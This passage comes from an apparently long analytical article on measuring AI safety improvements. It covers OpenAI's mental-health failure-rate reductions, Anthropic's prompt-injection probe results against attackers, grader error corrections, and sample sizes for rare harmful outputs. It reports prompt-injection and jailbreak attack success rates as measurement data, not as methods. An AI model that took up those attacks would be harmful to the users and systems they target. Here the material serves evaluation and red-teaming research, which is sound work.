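The experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two methods compared it with the August version of GPT-5. Because rate ratios multiply, we can check whether the different baselines alone could explain the gap. In mental health, the new model's failure rate was 0.61 times GPT-4o's according to the experts and 0.35 times August GPT-5's in production. If only the baseline differed, August GPT-5 would have failed 0.61 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.7, times as often as GPT-4o. The same calculation gives 1.4 for self-harm and 2.9 for emotional reliance. It would be surprising if August GPT-5, the newer of the two, had been that much worse in all three areas, so the prompts and graders probably matter too.

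Chance may also have affected the expert figures. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, which matches OpenAI's statement that experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses, so the sample of 677 probably includes responses from both models. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these the experts found undesirable. If the 677 were split evenly between the models and the experts objected to 40 percent of GPT-4o's responses, the 95 percent interval for the 39 percent reduction runs from 23 to 51 percent. If they objected to only 10 percent, it runs from a 64 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. The higher rate seems more likely because OpenAI describes the conversations as challenging.

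### Different prompts

OpenAI chose the conversations in its automated tests because they were likely to produce undesired responses. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the tests around cases its existing models didn't yet handle well.

Selecting prompts this way can create a reduction on its own. Suppose two models each fail on 5 percent of a large pool of prompts, but the new model fails on only half of the prompts that the old model fails. If testers keep only the prompts that the old model failed, its failure rate is 100 percent and the new model's is 50 percent. That is a 50 percent reduction, although the models are equally safe across the whole pool. Selection alone could produce a reduction of about 90 percent only if the two models' failures were almost unrelated, which is unlikely for two versions of GPT-5. But selection may well explain part of the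 reduction.

The addendum compares the same two versions of GPT-5 on other prompts, again with language models as graders. These are some of the results, converted into failure rates:

| Category | August | October | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | −95% |
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | −90% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | −44% |
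| Threatening harassment | 34.7% | 29.4% | −15% |
| Threatening hate | 22.0% | 20.9% | −5% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | +12% |

The two largest reductions are on the tests that OpenAI created for this update. This is partly expected, since the update was meant to improve the behaviors they measure and not, for example, the handling of extremism.

The self-harm results are more revealing because the topic stays the same. The post's automated test shows a 61 percent reduction, and the addendum's two tests show 47 and 44 percent. The August model complied 77 percent of the time on the post's test, which is lower than on either of the addendum's tests, so it can't be an average of the two. The post must have used harder prompts or a stricter standard.

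### Different graders

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and used them both to train the model and to track its performance. A model trained this way could improve more when graded against the guides than when judged by clinicians, who may care about other things. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The production estimate also depends on the system that finds sensitive conversations, which OpenAI says flags some that aren't sensitive.

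The production figures may also reflect changes other than the new model. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65 percent reduction to "additional safeguards and the improved model". Around the same time, it had started routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. An expert who compares two models' responses to the same conversation would not see the effect of that routing.

### The missing production rate

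Production traffic is the closest of the three measurements to what users experienced, but OpenAI doesn't give the failure rate before or after the update. It reports only that an estimated 0.01 percent of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A 65 percent reduction would prevent 13 failures per million messages if the August model failed on 20 percent of those 100, but fewer than one if it failed on 1 percent.

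The 73 percent failure rate from the automated test cannot fill this gap. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average production traffic. It also warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can significantly change the reported numbers.

### One safeguard against two attackers

OpenAI changed the baseline, prompts and graders at once. The two coding tables in Anthropic's September system card are closer to a controlled comparison because they use the same 40 scenarios with different attackers. They predate Anthropic's newest model, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but they're still useful for testing whether a relative reduction holds when the attacker changes.

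The probes' percent reductions were similar against both versions of Shade for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but not for Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. The table below adds 95 percent intervals, calculated as if all attempts were independent:

| Model | Reduction, older attacker | Reduction, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 78% (74 to 81) | 77% (76 to 79) |
| Opus 5, with thinking | 85% (79 to 90) | 80% (79 to 81) |
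| Fable 5 | 75% (71 to 79) | 61% (59 to 62) |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | about 70% (35 to 88) | 19% (13 to 24) |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 33% rise (37% fall to 182% rise) | 7% (3 to 10) |

Fable 5.1's two results agree closely, but they show how well the probes protect Claude Opus 4.8 and provide little evidence about Fable 5.1 itself. In the older test, filters sent 95 percent of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. All of the successes in the newer test also came through Opus 4.8. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 alone against the older attacker, the probes cut the attack success rate by 70 percent with thinking and 76 percent without.

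The reduction for Opus 5 rose from 68 to 85 percent when Anthropic started to include the fallback to Opus 4.8. In July, without the fallback, the probes cut the model's rate against the older attacker from 0.56 to 0.18 percent. In September, with 57 percent of requests going to Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 2.68 to 0.39 percent.

### How much of the difference is noise

Sonnet 5 had no fallback, so its results describe the model itself. With thinking off, chance easily explains the apparent conflict between the two attackers, because the interval for the 33 percent rise includes a 7 percent fall.

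With thinking, the gap between 70 and 19 percent is harder to dismiss. The older result, 70 percent, comes from about 25 successes without probes and 7 with them. Anthropic's earlier system card for Sonnet 5 also listed a run "without thinking", but Gray Swan later found that thinking had been on in that run because of a changed default setting. The run was therefore close to a repeat of the one with thinking. In it, the probes cut the rate from 0.29 to 0.13 percent, or from about 23 successes to 10, a reduction of 57 percent.

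The difference between about 70 and 57 percent shows how much such results can vary when little has changed. Combining the two runs gives 48 successes without probes and 17 with them, a 65 percent reduction (interval 38 to 80 percent), which is still well above 19 percent. If attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 280 comparisons.

But the attempts aren't independent. The successes without probes came from only seven scenarios in one run and six in the other. In the computer-use test, clustering made the standard error at least 1.5 times as large. A 1.5-fold increase here would make the gap only borderline statistically significant. The probes probably work less well for Sonnet 5 against the stronger attacker, but the older test is too small to show how much less.

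One possible explanation is that Sonnet 5 already resists most of the attacks that the probes catch. Suppose 80 of 100 attacks contain an obvious injected instruction, 20 contain a subtle one, and the probes catch only the obvious ones. If a model falls for every attack, adding the probes reduces the number of successful attacks from 100 to 20, an 80 percent reduction. If a model already ignores the obvious instructions but falls for the subtle ones, 20 attacks succeed with or without the probes, so the reduction is zero.

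The results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with thinking fit this pattern. Against the stronger attacker, their attack success rates were 91 and 19 percent without probes, but 18 and 16 percent with probes. Fable 5 fits less well, since its rate with probes was 34 percent. If the explanation is right, a safeguard's percent reduction on a less robust model will overstate what it adds to a more robust one, even against the same attacks.

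Comparisons between models vary even more from test to test. Without the safeguards specific to prompt injection, Fable 5.1's attempt-level rate was lower than Fable 5's by 5 percent in the older coding test, 35 percent in the newer one, 56 percent in the browser test and 97 percent in the computer-use test. A developer could make the improvement look larger by reporting only the 97 percent. Anthropic attributes the 35 percent gap almost entirely to how the filters reroute requests, so most of that reduction does not reflect an improvement in the model.

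### Attempts or scenarios

The unit of counting can change the percentage even when the model, attacks and grader all stay the same. These results compare the same runs by attempt and by scenario, with thinking on:

| Test | Successful attempts | Change | Scenarios with a success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding, older attacker | 9.26% to 2.05% | −78% | 31 to 18 of 40 | −42% |
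| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% to 12.80% | −77% | 38 to 36 of 40 | −5% |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% to 18.21% | −80% | 40 to 40 of 40 | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, computer use | 12.0% to 6.21% | −48% | 6 to 9 of 14 | +50% |

The scenario count changes less in the coding tests because the attacker needs only one success in 200 attempts. If the probes cut an attack's chance of success per attempt from 10 percent to 2.2 percent, a 78 percent reduction, the attacker still has about a 99 percent chance of breaking the scenario.

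For Sonnet 4.6, the direction of the change depends on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. In Anthropic's computer-use test, safeguards roughly halved the number of successful attempts, from about 336 to 174, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from six to nine. A single lucky attempt is enough to add a scenario to the count, so the rise could easily be noise. The fall in successful attempts is better evidence that the safeguards helped, though the test had only 14 scenarios.

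The better unit depends on the attack. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. The attempt-level rate is the better guide to how many inboxes the attacker would compromise. The scenario-level rate is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying against one target and needs to succeed only once.

Some researchers count in a stricter way. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines how the reported attack success rate depends on the number of repeat successes that an attack needs before it counts. Raising that number from 1 to 10 can lower the rate sharply, though the attack itself is no weaker. This choice also affects percent reductions. Suppose a safeguard cuts an attack's chance of success per run from 90 to 80 percent:

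| Rule for counting a success | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| All of ten runs succeed | 34.9% | 10.7% | 69% |
| At least one of ten runs succeeds | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

### When attack success rates can be compared at all

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. For example, they note that comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate would be a poor way to judge the new treatment, however many patients took part. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to measure.

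Treating OpenAI's 65, 39 and 89 percent as three estimates of one number violates the first condition. The percentages measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, and averaging them to get 64 percent would be meaningless. Comparing Fable 5.1's attempt-level reduction with another model's scenario-level reduction would be invalid for the same reason.

Less visible settings can cause the same problem. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that the system prompt, the chat template, the model that writes the attacks and the attack budget materially change the success rate. It also argues that a single rate is incomplete without results for other variants of the same attack.

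A test can mismeasure harm if some of its prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts were harmless, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Harmless prompts can make a real improvement look smaller. If a test records 200 failures but 100 are answers to harmless questions, a safeguard that prevents 90 of the 100 real failures lowers the count to 110. The test then shows a 45 percent reduction, although harmful answers fell by 90 percent.

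Unless a report shows how a model responds without any attack, a reader might credit a jailbreak with answers that the model would have given anyway. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore measures the rate of unsafe responses to each set of prompts both unmodified and under attack, and interprets the two rates together. The effect can be large when testers also allow repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83 percent of the prompts. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88 percent on that model, with a somewhat different grader.

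Using the same grader for both systems can still produce a false reduction. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems both produce harmful output 50 percent of the time, and the grader is right 80 percent of the time on each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent. A developer could present this as a 23 percent reduction even though the true rates are the same.

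Changing the grader can reverse a result. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based grader, succeeded 24 percent of the time against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a grader based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64 and 36 percent. Going from Haiku to Sonnet looks like a 67 percent rise with the first grader and a 44 percent fall with the second. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a grader can also affect which responses are produced. If an attack stops as soon as one grader signals success, any other grader can score only the responses produced up to then.

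Comparisons between kinds of harm need particular care because test writers rarely make the prompts equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They consider the comparison reasonable if the prompts reflect what people ask a deployed system. By that standard, OpenAI's production figures are a better basis than its automated tests for saying that the update helped more with emotional reliance than with self-harm. This assumes that OpenAI detects and grades both kinds of conversation equally well.

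## How does grading error distort a reduction from a near-zero rate?

Grading errors distort a percentage reduction most when harmful outputs are rare. Because almost all outputs are then harmless, a grader that wrongly flags even a small share of them can produce more false flags than correct ones, which makes a true reduction look smaller. If the grader's only error is to miss the same share of harmful outputs from both models, the percentage reduction doesn't change. But if it makes different errors on the old and new models, it can create an apparent reduction or hide a real one.

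### Two error rates

A grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Many papers give the specificity instead, which is 1 − f. If the true harmful-output rate is p, the grader flags s × p of all outputs correctly and f × (1 − p) of them wrongly, so:

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

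A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1 percent can make a 90 percent reduction look like 58 percent. Suppose an old model produces 200 harmful outputs in 10,000 and a new model produces 20. The grader flags 180 of the old model's harmful outputs and 98 of its 9,800 harmless ones, so the observed rate is 2.78 percent instead of the true 2 percent. For the new model, it flags 18 harmful outputs and about 100 harmless ones, so the observed rate is 1.18 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

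The formula can also be written as f + (s − f) × p. Subtracting one observed rate from another cancels the f at the front, so the difference in percentage points shrinks only by the constant factor s − f, here 0.89. A ratio keeps the f in both rates. In every row of this table, the true reduction is 90 percent, or −230 log points:

| True rates | True fall in points | Observed fall in points | Observed reduction | Observed log points |
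|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 2% | 18 | 16.0 | 85% | −191 |
| 2% to 0.2% | 1.8 | 1.60 | 58% | −86 |
| 0.2% to 0.02% | 0.18 | 0.160 | 14% | −15 |
| 0.02% to 0.002% | 0.018 | 0.0160 | 1.6% | −1.6 |

About half of the percent reduction disappears when the true baseline is close to the false positive rate.

Grading error leaves a percentage-point reduction about the same size but makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 outputs per model, a fall from 0.2 to 0.02 percent means 2 harmful outputs instead of 20, a difference that chance would almost never produce. This grader would flag about 118 outputs and then 102, a difference of only 1.1 standard errors.

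Some graders are more accurate than this on some tests. A grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless outputs can't produce an observed rate far below 1 percent. Fable 5.1's observed rate on Anthropic's child safety test was 0.10 percent, so the false positive rate there is probably not much higher than that. But a false positive rate of 0.10 percent would be enough to explain the entire result.

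Missed cases have the opposite effect. If f is zero, the observed rate is s × p. A grader that catches half the harmful outputs would show a fall from 2 to 0.2 percent as a fall from 1 to 0.1 percent. The reduction is still 90 percent and the log ratio is unchanged, but the fall in percentage points is half its true size. The ratio is accurate only if the grader misses the same share of harmful outputs for both models. If the new model's failures are subtler and sensitivity drops from 0.9 to 0.45, the observed rate halves even if the true rate is unchanged.

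### A grader that treats the two models differently

Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of harmful outputs from two models that both have a true rate of 0.2 percent, but wrongly flags 1 percent of the old model's harmless outputs and only 0.5 percent of the new model's. The observed rate falls from 1.18 to 0.68 percent, a 42 percent reduction, although the true rate hasn't changed. A higher false positive rate on the new model can hide a real improvement. If the true rate falls from 2 to 0.2 percent but the false positive rate rises from 1 to 2.6 percent, the observed rate stays at about 2.8 percent.

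Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a grader shows a 23 percent reduction even though both true rates are 50 percent. This implies false positive rates of 30 and 16 percent. If the true rates were near zero, the same grader would show a false reduction of about 47 percent. They also cite a real case in which two graders often misclassified a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each model and each attack method.

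Attacks can also change how often a grader makes mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks automated graders against 6,442 human-verified labels and finds that standard graders significantly overestimate attack success. One reason is that attacks can produce distorted text unlike the harmful responses graders were trained to recognize. An attack may therefore score higher only because it triggers more false positives.

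Developers sometimes argue that false positives make their results conservative. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defense for models that process audio, compares a model grader with human labels on 500 responses. The grader flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people labeled safe (13.7 percent) and missed 3 of the 186 they labeled unsafe. The paper concludes that its results, if anything, underestimate the safety improvement.

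That is right if the grader's error rates are the same with and without the defense, but they may differ. According to the paper, the grader flags some safe responses because of their topic, and a defense that produces short refusals could reduce those false flags. If the true rate stayed at 5 percent while the false positive rate fell from 13.7 to 5 percent, the observed rate would fall by 46 percent. Comparing the grader's labels with the human labels, separately for defended and undefended responses, would show whether this happened.

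### How large grading errors are in practice

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports on automated graders at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The graders flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, but a second model re-examined those failures and did not confirm 94 percent of them. The observed failure rate was 5.6 percent, while the confirmed rate was only about 0.3 percent. On another occasion, a vendor upgraded the model behind a grader for factual accuracy, and this change alone lowered the pass rate from 97 to 11 percent in a day, an almost thirtyfold rise in the measured failure rate.

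The company then told its graders to fail only clear violations, chose a suitable model for each grader, and often required several runs to agree. On its benchmark of 2,482 cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Counting every flag as a failure would have shown a 98 percent reduction from changing the graders alone. The new graders still caught all 570 severe failures in a separate test set, but Rohlfs and colleagues had chosen those cases to be unambiguous, so sensitivity to subtler failures could have dropped.

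OpenAI faces the same problem when it looks for sensitive conversations in ChatGPT traffic. In a footnote to its October 2025 post, it describes a tradeoff between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (another name for sensitivity). The company has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

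OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania also appear in about one in 10,000 messages. In a million messages, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1 percent would find 90 of the 100 relevant messages and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. With a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, it would still wrongly flag about 100.

These detection errors don't necessarily distort OpenAI's reported reductions. If the model responds well in the conversations flagged by mistake, and precision (the share of flagged conversations that are relevant) stays constant, the errors lower the measured failure rate by the same proportion before and after the update, so the percentage reduction is unchanged. But if precision fell from 50 to 40 percent between the two measurements, the failure rate would appear to fall by 20 percent without any change in the model. The post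 gives neither precision nor recall.

Human grading has its own errors. If the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI were all equally accurate and made independent mistakes, their 71 to 77 percent agreement would mean that each was right about 82 to 87 percent of the time. If graders misjudged 15 percent of harmful responses and 15 percent of harmless ones, a true fall from 40 to 20 percent would look like a fall from 43 to 29 percent, so a 50 percent reduction would appear as 33 percent. A fall from 2 to 0.2 percent, which is a 90 percent reduction, would appear as 8 percent. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different professional views about the best response, which isn't error in the same sense.

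High agreement with the true labels does not show that a grader can detect harmful outputs. When only 0.2 percent of outputs are harmful, a grader that never flags anything is right 99.8 percent of the time.

### One set of requests, several success rates

In Nguyen and colleagues' repeated-request test of Llama 2, published in October 2026, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 100 tries depended heavily on the grader:

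| Grading method | Requests counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 model with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The refusal-phrase check counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of the listed phrases, so even an incoherent answer can count. The check was even less reliable for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, it counted 96 percent of those attempts as successful, while Qwen3 counted 2.7 percent. The team reviewed 50 final responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

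The apparent reduction between two models varies just as much. When an attack that repeatedly rephrases a request targets Qwen3 instead of Vicuna, its success rate rises from 98 to 100 percent under the phrase check. It falls from 34 to 8 percent under the classifier, a 76 percent reduction, and from 64 to 4 percent under the model grader, a 94 percent reduction. The graders may define success differently, so grading error may not explain all of these differences. The study has no independent reference labels for individual responses, and its manual review was subjective.

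False positives accumulate when each request is tried many times. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with a 1 percent false positive rate would count about 39.5 percent of requests as successful after 50 harmless answers to each, if its mistakes were independent. In the earlier example, where the rate falls from 2 to 0.2 percent, the true share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 100 would fall from 87 to 18 percent. The share measured with the grader would fall from 94 to 69 percent, so a 79 percent reduction would look like a 26 percent reduction.

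### Correcting the observed rate

If a tester knows the grader's error rates, the formula for the observed rate can be solved for the true one. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the original example, it turns 2.78 and 1.178 percent back into 2 and 0.2 percent. If both models share the same error rates, s − f cancels from the percent reduction, which becomes the observed fall divided by (observed baseline − f). The corrected reduction therefore doesn't depend on sensitivity, but it depends heavily on f:

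| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected old rate | Corrected new rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.09% | 1.31% | 58% |
| 0.5% | 2.55% | 0.76% | 70% |
| 0.9% | 2.11% | 0.31% | 85% |
| 1.0% | 2.00% | 0.20% | 90% |
| 1.1% | 1.89% | 0.09% | 95% |
| 1.2% | 1.78% | −0.02% | 101% |

The last row is impossible, so a false positive rate f of 1.2 percent doesn't fit the observed data. But testers rarely know f this precisely. If the grader wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 outputs that people had labeled harmless, the 95 percent interval for f would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent, which is wider than the range of f in the lower part of the table.

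This problem also occurs in medical studies. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) correct the results of an HIV survey in which 5.3 percent of 225 pregnant participants tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which a validation study had estimated from one wrong result among 32 people without HIV.

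An early coronavirus antibody study in Santa Clara County, California, had a similar weakness. About 1.5 percent of participants tested positive, and the study's 95 percent interval for the infection rate was 0.7 to 1.8 percent. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened the interval to 0.3 to 2.4 percent, mostly by allowing for differences in test accuracy between laboratories. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites a reanalysis with a lower limit of zero. It uses a specificity of 99.5 percent, with an interval from 98.8 to 99.8 percent, so false positives could have made up from about an eighth to four-fifths of the positive results.

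### Recent work on model graders

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to language models that grade other models. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both the test and the human-labeled outputs used to measure the grader's errors. When the observed rate is low, their rule for dividing the labeling assigns most of it to harmless outputs. For the grader in the example and an observed rate of 1.18 percent, the rule gives about 27 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

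The labeled set doesn't need to have the same share of harmful outputs as the test. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found almost no bias in the Rogan-Gladen correction when the two shares differed, although the paper's own method became biased. At a true rate of 0.2 percent, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain only about two harmful ones, so testers can add known harmful outputs to the labeled set if they are as hard to grade as those in the test.

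*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction for a model that judges whether two peer reviews make the same criticism. The grader's sensitivity was 87.1 percent and its specificity 96.8 percent. With those figures, the correction leaves an observed rate of 20 percent at about 20 percent but lowers 5 percent to about 2.1 percent. The calculated reduction between the two rates would rise from 75 percent to 89 percent.

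Using the same grader error rates to correct two models' scores can make the comparison between them less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw labels showed Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with an s − f of only 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small s − f magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and each model's own.

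Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A newer method, PPI++, adjusts the estimate directly with human labels for each model. It got the direction right but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends publishing s − f for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when either looks bad.

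Some safety decisions require only that the harmful-output rate be below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the formula for grading error to convert such a limit into an observed rate, then lower that rate to allow for uncertainty. With the example grader, a limit of 0.2 percent becomes an observed rate of 1.18 percent before the allowance. If the grader's error rates were estimated from 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful labeled outputs, and the estimates were exactly right, a model tested on 10,000 outputs would pass only with an observed rate below about 0.63 percent. A model with no harmful outputs would almost always fail, because the grader would wrongly flag 1 percent of its outputs on average.

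When flags are rare, people can often check all of them, which removes most of the false positives without having to estimate f. In the original example, the grader flags about 396 of 20,000 outputs. Accurate reviewers would keep 180 from the old model and 18 from the new one, which restores the 90 percent reduction. They would still miss the harmful outputs that the grader didn't flag, so testers also need to compare the grader's sensitivity on known harmful outputs from each model.

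## How much testing does it take to show that a near-zero rate has fallen?

Showing that a harmful-output rate has fallen from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 3,700 prompts per model, and the number grows tenfold each time the baseline drops tenfold. About 300 prompts are enough to show that one model's rate is below 1 percent, if none of them draws a harmful output. Many safety tests are therefore big enough to put an upper bound on one model's rate but far too small to show that a new model has halved it.

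### Limiting one rate and comparing two

Kaur separates these two tasks because they need very different amounts of data. Showing that a rate is below 1 percent takes 299 prompts with no harmful output, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

A comparison is harder because chance affects both counts. Its statistical power is the probability that the test will detect a real difference of a given size. For a fall from p₁ to p₂, the number of prompts per model that gives 80 percent power is approximately

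n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With this n, the true difference is 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors from zero. The 1.645 gives a one-sided test, which can detect only falls, at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a fall that didn't happen. The 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent, the square bracket is 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is 3,679, which matches Kaur's figure. A two-sided test, which can also detect rises, needs about 4,670.

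Kaur also simulated this comparison for two widely used sets of harmful prompts, and found a power of 22.6 percent for AdvBench (520 prompts) and 18.7 percent for HarmBench (400 prompts). The formula gives 24 and 20 percent, so the simulation looks right. If anything, these figures are too high, because the test that Kaur simulated is unreliable for small counts, and on 520 prompts the two models would average only about five and three harmful outputs. Under that test, a fall from three harmful outputs to zero is significant, although if two equally safe models produced three between them, all three would come from the first model one time in eight. With an exact test based on coin tosses, the power on AdvBench drops to about 13 percent.

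The requirements grow quickly as the baseline falls:

| Baseline | Prompts per model to detect a halving | Clean prompts to show the rate is below the baseline | Chance that a model at the baseline passes 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 340 | 29 | almost 0% |
| 1% | 3,679 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | about 37,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 0.01% | about 371,000 | 29,956 | 95% |
| 0.001% | about 3.7 million | 299,572 | 99.5% |

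A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59 percent of the time, so a perfect score there can't distinguish it from a much safer model.

For the rare rates, each row of the halving column gives enough prompts to expect about 37 harmful outputs from the old model and 18 or 19 from the new one. Larger reductions take fewer prompts to detect. With a baseline of 0.1 percent, detecting an 80 percent reduction takes about 11,600 prompts per model, while detecting a 20 percent reduction takes about 278,000.

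A well-measured baseline also helps. If the developer had tested the old model enough to know its 1 percent rate almost exactly, the new model would need about 2,000 prompts instead of 3,700. This works only if the prompts and the grader haven't changed since.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should sway someone undecided between two possible rates. On 520 prompts, a clean result is 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. Exactly one harmful output is still about seven times as likely at the lower rate, since a model at 1 percent would average five. But a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent. For a clean result to be ten times as likely at the lower rate, a developer would need to test 458 prompts in the first comparison and 4,602 in the second.

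### Why 2,800 attempts can be worth 560

All of these numbers assume independent trials. The 2,800 attempts in Anthropic's computer-use test aren't independent, because they consist of 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Survey statisticians allow for such clustering by dividing the number of trials by a design effect:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of attempts at the same scenario. ρ is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if they always have the same result.

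All five successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario, which implies a ρ of about 0.02. The design effect is then 1 + 199 × 0.02, or 4.98, so the 2,800 attempts are equivalent to about 560 independent ones. This figure is rough because five successes are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. But because m is so large, even a correlation that looks negligible reduces the effective sample size by about four-fifths.

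More attempts at the same scenarios would hardly help. Doubling the attempts per scenario from 200 to 400 would raise the effective sample only from about 560 to 620, and no number of attempts could raise it above 700 (14 ÷ 0.02). Using the same extra attempts on 14 new scenarios would double the effective sample from about 560 to 1,120.

Fixed prompt sets have this problem too, since test writers often build many prompts from one template. Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts were 52 families of ten paraphrases, and a model failed on either all of a family or none of it. With a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, the model would pass the entire test 95 percent of the time instead of 59 percent.

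Kaur's historical example is the model card for Claude 2, from July 2023. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal to four of them. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with an exact 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. A claim about deployment needs the rate per response, because responses are what users receive, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses. According to the card, the model gave in on about half of its responses to one of the four prompts. If a single bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the total was between 5 and 18, or 0.3 to 1.1 percent of responses.

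### Giving both models the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, testers can compare them prompt by prompt. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which exactly one model fails, because the others don't help show which model is safer. If the models are equally safe, either one is equally likely to be the one that failed on each of these prompts, so the exact version of the test again treats them as a series of fair coin tosses.

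Suppose an old model fails on 40 of 1,000 prompts and a new model fails on 25. A test that treats the results as separate samples gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. If both models failed on the same 20 prompts, the old model failed alone on 20 and the new one failed alone on 5. The exact McNemar p-value is then 0.004, which is strong evidence of an improvement. If they shared only one failure, which is about what chance would produce, the old model failed alone on 39 and the new one on 24. The p-value is then about 0.08, so pairing the results by prompt doesn't help.

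Pairing helps most when the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also fails. Detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent then takes about 1,340 prompts per model instead of 3,679. With that many prompts, there is an 80 percent chance of finding at least five that only the old model fails. Five such prompts, and none that only the new model fails, give a one-sided p-value of 1/32.

When both models answer the same prompts, a two-sided exact test at the usual 5 percent level needs at least six prompts on which only the old model fails. Five give a p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06. If the old model failed only five times, the test therefore cannot show that the rate has fallen.

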